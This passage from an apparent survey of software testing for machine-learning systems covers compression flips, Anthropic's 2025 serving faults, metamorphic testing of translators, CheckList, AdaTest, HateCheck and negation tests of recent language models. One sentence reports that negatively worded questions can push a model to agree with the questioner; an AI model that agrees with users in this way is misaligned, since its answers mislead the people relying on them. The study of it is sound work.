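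Developers who repair conversions by hand often change something other than the converter. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that developers resolved 15.6 per cent of the conversion faults it examined by correcting how they called the converter, and 13.6 per cent by altering the original model. In one case, several people advised a developer to correct the input's shape, but only a newer version of TensorFlow solved the problem.

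### Flips in language models

Developers usually judge a compressed language model by its accuracy on standard questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) instead compares the compressed model's individual answers with the original's and calls the changed answers "flips". Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 per cent, but flips often reached 5 per cent or more, with a maximum of 13.6 per cent. The exception was the quantization method GPTQ, which caused hardly any flips when it stored the weights in 8 bits and kept the intermediate results in 16.

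Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. On 20 of the questions, it is almost undecided between the right answer and a wrong one, and it happens to choose correctly on 10. Compression shifts the scores slightly and changes half of these 20 answers at random. The copy loses 5 correct answers and gains 5, so its accuracy is still 70 per cent although 10 answers have changed. In general, with G gains and L losses on n questions,

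change in accuracy = (G − L) / n, and flips = (G + L) / n.

Dutta and colleagues found it puzzling that wrong answers became right about as often as right ones became wrong. Near ties are a likely explanation, since a small random shift can change a close decision in either direction. A tester who counts only these two kinds of change will miss changes from one wrong answer to another.

Whether flips matter depends on how the model will be used. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely matches the model's intended work. If it does not, the gains and losses may not cancel out on the new task. Counting flips is also more sensitive than comparing accuracy scores, because it compares the models question by question. With 1,000 questions and 70 per cent accuracy, the standard error of an accuracy score is about 1.4 percentage points, so a small real decline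 can go undetected.

A flip is a coarse measure, because it occurs only when the top answer changes. *One Model, Two Precisions* includes a score for smaller shifts, which is 1 minus the probability that the copy gives to the original's answer. If the original gives answer A a probability of 0.90 and the copy gives it 0.55, A may remain the top answer, but the score rises from 0.10 to 0.45. The code also adds random noise of the same average size as the rounding errors, so that a tester can check whether rounding does more damage than the noise. However, the code only simulates quantization and then computes at 16-bit precision, so this kind of test would miss a bug in the code that handles 4-bit or 8-bit numbers on a real device.

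Compression can damage a model's reasoning even when its final answers stay the same. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) examines compression of the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for earlier text to avoid recomputing them. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best compression methods preserved many of the final answers, but most of the correct ones came with invalid or incomplete reasoning. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one method slightly raised accuracy while badly damaging the reasoning. The uncompressed model also guessed some GPQA answers, so a fair test compares the compressed model's reasoning with the original's rather than with a perfect proof. On questions whose answers depended on evidence in a long text, accuracy collapsed when compression removed that evidence.

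### The faults in serving Claude in 2025

A company can also run one language model on several kinds of hardware, in effect maintaining several converted versions. Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three faults degraded some responses that August and September.

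A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. After a misrouted message, a user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems.

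On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its TPU servers. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

The remaining fault had a longer history. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random from the most likely ones. The probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's compiler carried out some operations in 32 bits to save time, so different operations could identify different tokens as the most probable. Suppose the top probability is 0.501. This 16-bit format has no number between 0.5 and about 0.504, so it rounds 0.501 to 0.5. If one operation sets the cut-off at 0.501 and another compares the rounded value with it, the most probable token is excluded.

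In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that some of the most probable tokens were missing and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate compiler bug. This bug sometimes made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a differential test could have exposed the bug if it had used one of those batch sizes.

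Anthropic's checks before release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trials on a small share of traffic. Anthropic gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not lead to a wrong final answer. The evaluations were noisy, and the faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

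In its first weeks, the routing error would have been hard to detect with a benchmark. Even if every misrouted request had received a wrong answer, accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 80 per cent accuracy. An evaluation that bypassed the live routing system would not have triggered the fault at all.

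Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. On 12 September, it announced in a public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that one of the problems also affected Opus 3. It could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, added tests for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which gives the share of requests affected only for the routing error.

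### Comparing hosts, and getting the same answer twice

Several companies may host the same open model, each with its own quantization, hardware and software. Because the model's weights are published, a tester can run them at full precision, send the same prompts to every host, and compare the hosts' outputs with this reference. An outsider cannot do this for Claude, whose weights are not public.

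Language models usually choose tokens at random, so one differing answer is not enough to show that a host differs from the reference model. The tester has to compare how often each answer occurs. If the reference answers "yes" to a question 60 per cent of the time, a host that matches it should answer "yes" about 120 times in 200 attempts, with a standard deviation of 7. A count of 112 is within the normal range, but a count of 90 almost certainly means that the host differs from the reference. The cause could be quantization, a bug, or extra instructions that the host adds to each prompt.

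Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, so the model always chooses the most probable token. Answers may still vary because a server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice. If rounding changed one token in 1,000, a 500-token answer would stay identical only 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61 per cent of the time.

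Engineers can stop a model's answers from varying with batch size by making the chip add numbers in the same order for every batch, but this may slow the model down, because the fastest order often depends on the batch size. Anthropic accepted a similar, minor loss of efficiency when it moved some operations to 32 bits. Where answers still vary, the tester needs to run the original model repeatedly to get a baseline, as with flaky driving simulations. If two runs of the original disagree on 3 per cent of the questions, and a compressed copy disagrees with the original on 4 per cent, there is little evidence that compression damaged the model.

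## Testing machine translation by changing one word or phrase

Testers can compare a compressed model with its original, but a translation service has no such reference. A human translation is only a partial substitute because most sentences have several good translations. For example, "10 years from now" and "after 10 years" mean the same thing, as do "On Friday, we went to the movies" and "We went to the movies on Friday". A tester who required two translations to match word for word would reject many good ones.

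The usual automatic score, BLEU, measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. It requires a human translation, and omitting a short phrase may lower the score only slightly even if the omission changes the meaning. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) describes a visitor who used Google Translate to read Zurich Zoo's ticket rules. The German text offered free entry to children up to age 15 on their birthday. The English version was fluent but omitted "on their birthday", and the zoo refused to let his 14-year-old son in free.

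According to *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024), Pesu and colleagues were the first to test translation with metamorphic relations, which need no human translation. Another early method, MT4MT, changed a name in a simple sentence such as "Tom likes Nike" and checked that no more than one word of the translation changed. MT4MT could not handle most real sentences.

### Comparing sentence structures

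He and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary news sentences. Their method, structure-invariant testing (SIT), expects two sentences that differ in one word to have translations with the same grammatical structure. It has five steps:

1. Hide a noun or adjective in the sentence and use BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to suggest replacements of the same part of speech. Repeat this for the other nouns and adjectives.
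2. Translate the original sentence and all the new ones.
3. Run a parser on each translation to identify its grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb.
4. Calculate the distance between the original's translation and each of the others.
5. If a distance exceeds a chosen threshold, report the original sentence along with the new sentence whose translation is furthest from it.

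BERT predicts words that fit the rest of the sentence. Using a list of similar words instead might turn "He came to a fork in the road" into "He came to a plate in the road", which makes no sense.

If c_r(T) is the number of relations of type r in translation T, the distance between two translations is

D(T, T′) = Σ_r |c_r(T) − c_r(T′)|.

In one example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and its translation was still correct when "cute" replaced "smart". When "tall" replaced "smart", it mistranslated the sentence as "I live on campus, I am tall". The table gives one plausible parse of the three translations, though parsers label some of these relations differently.

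| Relation | "smart" | "cute" | "tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subject of a verb or adjective | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noun in a phrase such as "on campus" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Word that introduces or closes such a phrase | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Adjective describing a noun | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Particle linking the adjective to the noun | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second clause | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comma | 0 | 0 | 1 |
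| **Distance from "smart"** | – | **0** | **7** |

He and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 4 for finding as many errors as possible, so SIT would report "tall" but not "cute".

The researchers tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator on 200 English sentences from CNN articles about politics and business. SIT reported 92 sentences for Google and 100 for Bing. They found real translation errors in 64 of the Google sentences and 70 of the Bing sentences, a precision of about 70 per cent for each service. Comparing the translations character by character lowered precision to 55 per cent for Google and 59 per cent for Bing. Increasing the threshold to 15 raised precision to 86 per cent for Bing but produced fewer reports.

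A report counted as correct if either of its two translations contained any error, even one unrelated to the difference in structure. The researchers inspected only the reported sentences, so they did not measure how often the unreported ones were mistranslated. If half of those had errors, a precision of 70 per cent would be only a modest improvement on picking sentences at random.

### Expecting the other words to stay the same

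*Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced TransRepair, which compares the words in translations, whereas SIT compares grammar and ignores most of the wording. TransRepair replaces a noun, adjective or number in the source sentence with one that appears in similar contexts. The rest of the translation should stay the same.

It is hard to tell which Chinese characters translate the changed word. TransRepair therefore finds the stretches where the two translations differ, deletes them one at a time, and uses the highest resulting similarity score. One of its similarity scores is the number of characters that the two texts share in the same order, divided by the length of the longer text.

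For example, Google Translate's Chinese version of "Men do good research in computer science" described the research as "very good", but changing "men" to "women" produced "a lot of" research instead. Deleting the words for "men" and "women" shortens the translations from 17 and 16 characters to 15 and 14, of which 13 match in order, so the score is 13/15 ≈ 0.87. This is below the 0.963 limit set by Sun and colleagues, so the pair counts as inconsistent. If both translations had used "very good", the score would have been 1.

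They generated 4,692 new sentences and checked 400, of which 397 were suitable for testing. In one of the unsuitable sentences, "a great shame" had become "a good shame". They then compared 298 pairs of Google translations by hand and judged 107 of them inconsistent. The program flagged 113 pairs, including 91 of the 107 inconsistent ones, so it raised 22 false alarms and missed 16 inconsistencies.

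TransRepair can also repair a translation without access to the translator's code. It translates up to 16 variants of the sentence, picks the translation most similar to the others, and puts the original word back. In one case, this restored the missing words "one of" in a sentence about pressing one of 41 call buttons. By TransRepair's own scores, the method repaired about 28 per cent of the inconsistencies in Google's translations.

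More consistent translations were not always better. Sun and colleagues examined 39 repaired pairs from Google and found that 33 had become more consistent. Of the 78 translations in those pairs, however, only 22 had improved, while 48 were no better or worse and 8 had become worse. The repair works like a majority vote because it chooses the translation most similar to the others, so it does not remove errors that appear in most of the variants.

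He and colleagues tried retraining instead, using their own translation model. After they trained it on corrected versions of 105 faulty translations, it translated all 105 sentences correctly. Because they tested it on the same sentences, this shows only that the model could learn the corrections. The model's BLEU score on separate data is better evidence that other sentences benefited, but it rose by only 0.13 on a scale that normally runs to 100.

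### Changing the meaning or the context

A translator that ignores a word can pass both of these tests, because its translations stay the same when that word changes. *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (2020), by Gupta, He and colleagues, presents PatInv, a method for detecting this fault. PatInv replaces a word with one that has a different meaning, or removes a word or phrase, and reports a violation if the translation does not change at all. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) therefore puts PatInv in a separate class from methods that expect similar translations.

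In one case, PatInv changed "The South has emerged as a hub of new auto manufacturing" to "The South has died as a hub". Google translated both into the same Chinese sentence, which meant that the South had become a hub. PatInv needs no parser for the target language because it checks only whether the translations are identical, so Gupta and colleagues could test translation into Hindi as well as Chinese. Using the same 200 CNN sentences, they found 452 violations that revealed real errors, with a precision of 56.6 per cent. An optional filter removed altered sentences that were too similar in meaning to the original. At a strict setting, it left 28 violations, all of which revealed real errors.

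Purity, from *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020), keeps a phrase the same and changes the words around it. The principle comes from programming, where a referentially transparent expression has the same value wherever it appears. Purity extracts a noun phrase from a sentence, translates it both alone and inside the longer text, and counts the words (characters for Chinese) in the first translation that are missing from the second.

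Bing correctly translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" by itself. When "Holmes in" came before it, the translation meant roughly "Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie". Three of the nine characters in the first translation are missing from the second, so Purity reports this obvious error when set to allow a difference of up to two characters but misses it when set to allow three.

Ji, Feng and Liu present a related method, which adds to an existing sentence, in *Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance*. From 600 sentences, it found between 1,590 and 2,212 errors in each of three services, with a precision of about 77 per cent. By the time they submitted the paper, Bing had fixed 32.0 per cent of the errors they had reported, Google 15.4 per cent and Youdao, a Chinese service, 14.3 per cent. Some of these fixes may have come from routine updates. When He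 and colleagues reran SIT on the same 200 sentences for the Purity study, its precision for Google had fallen from about 70 to 65 per cent, and they attributed such changes to service updates.

### Why the false-positive rates vary

The Purity and PatInv studies tested all four methods on the 200 CNN sentences. The table combines their results for English-to-Chinese translation by Google and Bing.

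| Method | Reports | Real errors | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIT | 205 | 135 | 34% |
| TransRepair | 180 | 113 | 37% |
| PatInv, replacing a word | 641 | 365 | 43% |
| PatInv, removing a word or phrase | 77 | 46 | 40% |
| Purity, no difference tolerated | 420 | 331 | 21% |
| Purity, up to two characters tolerated | 122 | 115 | 6% |

The share of false reports in individual settings ranged more widely, from 0 to 57 per cent. Purity with a tolerance of five characters produced 13 reports, none of them false. PatInv's removals in political sentences on Google Translate produced 14 reports, of which 8 were false. Both samples are very small, and the strict tolerance that removed Purity's false reports also removed over 95 per cent of the real errors it had found.

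The false-positive rates vary partly because researchers calculate them differently. TransRepair's 22 false alarms are 7 per cent of all the Google pairs that Sun and colleagues checked, 12 per cent of the consistent pairs, and 19 per cent of the pairs that the program flagged. TransRepair's rate rises to 37 per cent in the table partly because the later researchers looked for actual translation errors, whereas Sun and colleagues had looked for inconsistencies. The later researchers also had to rebuild the program because its code was not public, and they used a looser definition of similar words.

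The altered sentence can cause a false positive. SIT once turned the idiom "on the way" into "on the fact", which had a very different translation. PatInv changed "They left out that the pilots were not trained" to "They leaves out", which has an agreement error but nearly the same meaning, so an identical translation would have been reasonable. Gupta and colleagues counted this report as a false positive because the new sentence was ungrammatical, even though it led them to a real error. The Hindi translation meant "They said that the pilots were not trained", which is wrong for the original sentence too.

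Parsers also make mistakes. In a sentence about car manufacturing "by foreign makers thanks to lower manufacturing costs", Purity's parser labeled "foreign makers thanks" a noun phrase, and the translation of that phrase alone expressed gratitude. Parser errors caused six of Purity's false positives, and a name with two accepted Chinese spellings caused one. Most of the others occurred because a phrase had more than one correct translation. For example, Bing used two different Chinese words for "parts" in "other parts of the world", both correct.

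### Errors that survive the change

SIT, TransRepair and Purity can miss an error that occurs in both translations. If a translator drops "on their birthday" from the zoo's rules, it may drop the phrase again when SIT replaces "valid" with "official" later in the sentence. The two translations then have the same structure, so SIT reports no error. PatInv could expose the error by removing the birthday phrase from the German text, because the English translation would not change.

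Other errors leave the sentence structure intact. A translation that turned "dog bites man" into "man bites dog" would still have one subject, one verb and one object, so SIT's distance would be zero. Gupta and colleagues recall that Norway's cooks at the 2018 Winter Olympics ordered 1,500 eggs through Google Translate, which changed the number to 15,000 in Korean. TransRepair might replace 1,500 with another number, but it is designed to ignore the changed word when it compares the translations, so it could miss the extra zero. PatInv could catch this error only if it replaced 1,500 with 15,000, and BERT might never generate that replacement. *SemMT* (2020) describes a method intended to catch such errors by checking whether the translation keeps the sentence's meaning.

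The methods found largely different errors. Purity found 265 wrong translations, SIT 205 and TransRepair 132, but only 14 appeared in all three sets. SIT and TransRepair create new sentences that Purity never translates. The three sets could overlap only where the methods had translated the same text, so the small overlap does not mean that each method overlooked everything the others found.

### When the translator is a large language model

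These results describe translation services as they were around 2020. A large language model can also translate, but the tester has to give it an instruction such as "Translate this into Chinese". Cho and colleagues recommend keeping the instruction the same for the source and follow-up inputs, so that only the text changes.

Random variation between identical requests is a greater difficulty. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also note this in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies. Such variation can make SIT or TransRepair report a false positive.

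Random variation can make PatInv miss errors. Suppose a model ignores a word and randomly gives one of two translations of the sentence, the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. Changing the word has no effect on these odds, but the outputs before and after the change are identical in only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of tests. PatInv would miss the error in the other 48 per cent. Repeated runs would help, as with flaky driving simulations.

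Language models can also write the follow-up sentences, which Zheng and colleagues expect to make the sentences more natural and varied. This might prevent mistakes such as "on the fact", but it would not solve the problem that a sentence can have several correct translations. Cho and colleagues, who tested language models on a range of language tasks, found false positives unavoidable even when a language model made the changes. About 60 per cent of the violations they inspected were real, similar to the figures for SIT and PatInv.

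A more accurate translator would also increase the share of reports that are false positives. TransRepair detected 85 per cent of the inconsistent Google pairs and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the consistent ones. With 36 per cent of pairs inconsistent, 81 per cent of its reports were correct. If a better translator were inconsistent on 5 per cent of pairs and those two rates stayed the same, only about 28 per cent of the reports would be correct.

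## CheckList and behavioral tests for language models

The translation methods alter whatever words a sentence contains, so a tester learns that a translation is wrong but not which kinds of language the translator handles badly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that organizes tests by linguistic skill instead. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities a model should have and whose columns are types of test.

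CheckList suggests ten capabilities as a starting point: knowing the important words for the task, recognising synonyms and antonyms, tolerating typos, handling names, being fair, understanding the order of events, understanding negation, working out what a pronoun refers to, telling who did what to whom, and being logically consistent. Testers should add others that matter for their task.

### Three types of test

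A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers, like a unit test for ordinary code. Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so they can use real, unlabelled text. Ribeiro and colleagues ran many of these tests on tweets to airlines. The table gives one example of each type for sentiment analysis, with the failure rate of Google's commercial service on the full test that the example comes from.

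| Test type | Capability | Example | The model passes if | Google's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Negation | "I didn't love the food." | It answers "negative" | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Names | "I want you guys to be the first to fly to Cuba", with "Canada" replacing "Cuba" | Its label stays the same, or its probability moves by no more than 0.1 | 20.8% |
| Directional | Vocabulary | "your service sucks", with "You are lame." added | The sentiment score does not rise by more than 0.1 | 34.6% |

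The negation example comes from a template, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." If a tester lists 4 negations, 10 verbs and 15 things, the program combines them into 4 × 10 × 15 = 600 sentences. The tester has to choose the right answer only once, because every sentence the template produces is negative. CheckList also helps fill the lists. Given "I really ___ the flight", a language model suggests words such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts them into positive, negative and neutral.

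### What directional tests add

A model that gives every input the same answer passes every invariance test. A directional test can expose such a model if it requires the score to change, but the "You are lame" test requires only that the score not rise, so the model passes that too.

CheckList's suite for duplicate questions includes stricter directional tests. In this task, a model decides whether two questions have the same meaning. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates. If the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, the answer should become "not duplicates". A model that always answers "duplicates" fails this test every time. One that always answers "not duplicates" passes it but fails another test, which rewords a question and requires the answer "duplicates".

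### Failure rates in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative adjectives | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
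| Changing a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

These failures were hard to predict from benchmark scores. BERT was 92.7 per cent accurate on film reviews and RoBERTa 94.8 per cent. BERT scored 91.5 per cent on the reviews that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8 per cent of the test sentences with a negation at the end. But Ribeiro and colleagues chose to print tests with high failure rates, so the table does not show how often the models fail in general.

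Some of the highest failure rates reflect the test set-up more than the models' handling of language. BERT failed on 98.4 per cent of neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", and RoBERTa on 95.4 per cent. Their training data had only positive and negative labels, and the researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of positive sentiment was between one third and two thirds.

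On the standard benchmark for duplicate questions, BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate than people. But RoBERTa treated pairs such as "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates every time. Swapping the order of the two questions in a pair changed 4.4 per cent of BERT's answers and 2.2 per cent of RoBERTa's, although order doesn't affect whether two questions are duplicates.

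A larger BERT model answered questions about short texts. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor, it wrongly chose the man 89.1 per cent of the time. When the roles were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed with "secretary", where the model wrongly chose the man 4.0 per cent of the time and the woman 60.5 per cent. A tester who looked only at the average error rate would have seen a problem with negation but missed the stereotype.

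### Trials with developers

Microsoft already tested its sentiment service with public benchmarks and its own sets of examples, including some for negation. Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind the service to a session of about five hours. The team came up with roughly 30 tests and had time to build about 20. Some of the tests covered cases that the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". The team reported many previously unknown bugs, but the researchers do not say how many.

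The researchers then ran a controlled comparison with 18 people who knew the field. Each had two hours to test how well BERT detects duplicate questions, using only minimum functionality tests. One group had no help, another received the list of capabilities, and a third received the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
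| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Giving participants the list accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. Adding templates multiplied the number of test cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference too small to trust with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, and a new person who rated the same bugs afterwards reached nearly the same totals.

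### Limits of template tests

Failures on template sentences show that a model has not learned a general rule for negation. The failure rate does not predict the model's error rate on real tweets, because template sentences can be unnatural. Few passengers would write "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

The failure rate also depends on the template. RoBERTa failed 34.4 per cent of tests with pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", but none with pairs about someone's life before and after becoming an agent. Both templates test the difference between "before" and "after", so a tester who wrote only one would have reached the wrong conclusion. Adding more names or jobs to a template doesn't solve this, because the sentences keep the same structure.

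People can disagree about which way the output should change. One test checks that adding "You are brilliant" to a tweet does not lower the predicted sentiment, but after a complaint about a delayed flight the phrase is probably sarcastic. The relation may also suit only some kinds of output. Zheng and colleagues give the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". The label should remain "positive", but a numerical score could reasonably rise.

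Passing a simple test is also weak evidence. All three commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this did not show that they were fair, and a later study found that Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative.

### AdaTest

That study was Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. Their program, AdaTest, uses a language model to write the tests and a person to judge them:

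1. The person starts with a few tests on one topic, which the model under test may pass.
2. The program puts about seven of them into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones.
3. The program runs these on the model under test and ranks them by how close they come to failing.
4. The person reads the top few, keeps the valid ones, and sorts them into topics. These become examples for the next round.

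In one session, the sentiment model gave "This is not good" a zero probability of being positive. That probability rose with later suggestions, from 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" to 0.6 for a similar sentence about Thai escargot, and finally to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good", a clear failure.

Ten experts used AdaTest and CheckList to test Microsoft's sentiment service and a text-completion model, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Some were in topics where the sentiment service had failure rates of 4 per cent or less on the original CheckList tests. The service labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. Because AdaTest searches for failures, its results show how quickly a person can find them rather than how common they are.

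Ribeiro and Lundberg also measured the effect of training a model on template sentences. They started with a RoBERTa model that failed 22 of the 53 topics in the CheckList suite for duplicate questions, and trained it further on 50 examples from each of several failed topics. This often fixed the failures in those topics but caused new ones in others. After training on six topics, accuracy on a harder set of question pairs fell from 44.4 to 32.9 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary validation questions fell by less than one point, so testing on those questions alone would not have revealed the damage.

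In one repair, for example, a topic contained pairs such as "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?", which count as duplicates. After training on them, the model also labeled unrelated pairs built around "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. It had learned the pattern "more, less" instead of the meanings of the words, and no test in the suite covered that mistake.

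The researchers used AdaTest to search for new failures after each round of training and added them to the next round. Accuracy on the harder pairs rose to 53.8 per cent. However, *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023), which introduces a competing tool, reports about five further kinds of failure for each of six CheckList concepts that AdaTest had supposedly repaired. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest's successor, AdaTest++, which lets the person judging an output answer "Not sure". This option is sensible because some expectations are open to dispute.

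### HateCheck

Specialists have built similar suites for single tasks. For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate and turned their concerns into tests for hate speech detectors. The suite has 3,728 cases in 29 tests, 18 for hateful content and 11 for harmless content that resembles it. For example, the harmless "I love immigrants" resembles the hateful "I hate immigrants".

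The researchers took more care than most to get the labels right. They left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful. Five people labelled each of the 3,901 original cases, and the researchers removed the 22 on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates.

They tested two versions of BERT trained on different data and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

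| Test | Correct answer | BERT, two versions | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | Hateful | 88.6 and 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| "[Group] lives do not matter." | Hateful | 85.0 and 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | Not hateful | 12.8 and 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 and 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

SiftNinja looks like the best product on harmless content because it called almost everything harmless. The contrasting tests reveal this, just as a directional test reveals a model that always gives the same answer. Perspective had the opposite fault and reacted to violent or insulting words even when the writer was rejecting them. On a real platform, it could have removed posts by people objecting to hate.

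*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. Translated templates need checking again, as Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) found in *SEAHateCheck*, which covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers reviewed 16,415 cases, and the researchers discarded about 17 per cent of them because they required all three reviewers to agree, a stricter rule than HateCheck's.

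### Models of 2025 and 2026

Later studies have applied behavioral tests to newer models, but they do not rerun the original CheckList sentences, so they cannot show exactly how much each failure rate has fallen. Models do seem much better at simple sentiment. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) adapted CheckList's capabilities to test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. On sentiment, GPT-4o passed 88 to 90 per cent of the negation tests and Gemini 78 to 88 per cent, compared with the near-total failures of 2019. In the larger experiment by Cho and colleagues, models violated metamorphic relations in about 18 per cent of cases on average.

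The figures from Racharak and colleagues are rough because each test used only 50 examples, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points at a pass rate of 85 per cent. Some of the failures are also debatable. GPT-4o called "I'm really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative, which many people would accept. It also changed its answer when a question about seating every US Chief Justice on a Boeing 737 became one about every female Chief Justice. The researchers suggest gender stereotyping, but the new question is confusing because no woman has held that office.

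Their lowest pass rates, 60 to 84 per cent, were for negation in yes-or-no questions. The metamorphic relation may partly explain this, because their formula requires the answer to reverse, but their example changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing.

The wording of a negated question can cause another problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that a question beginning "Is it not correct that" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, so a wrong answer may reflect this tendency rather than poor logic. The researchers therefore paired "Is it true that" with "Is it false that", which puts less pressure on the model to agree.

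*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that negation remains difficult. It pairs questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and measures how often a model that answered the original correctly gives the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 per cent, and six open models in 37 to 71 per cent.

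This works as a strict directional test because the answer has to change. In the closest CheckList test, a model was given the statement that Aaron was an editor and Mark was an actor, and had to answer who was not an actor. BERT failed every time. These rates probably overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because few people would ask for a city that is not the capital of Spain, and a model might take "not" for a mistake. But the models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the open models handle negation, which is to suppress the original answer, sometimes too weakly to overcome a strong preference for it.

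Ng and colleagues report that recent hate speech detectors still struggle with implicit hate and with posts that quote or answer hate to oppose it. Slang was the hardest for the models, and a template translated from English is unlikely to contain much slang unless local speakers add it.

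## LLMorph and half a million metamorphic tests of large language models

CheckList relies on people to think of tests for each task. Cho and colleagues instead gathered published metamorphic relations. They went through 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language, and catalogued 191 different relations for 24 tasks. Their program, LLMorph, implements 36 of these relations and runs them automatically.

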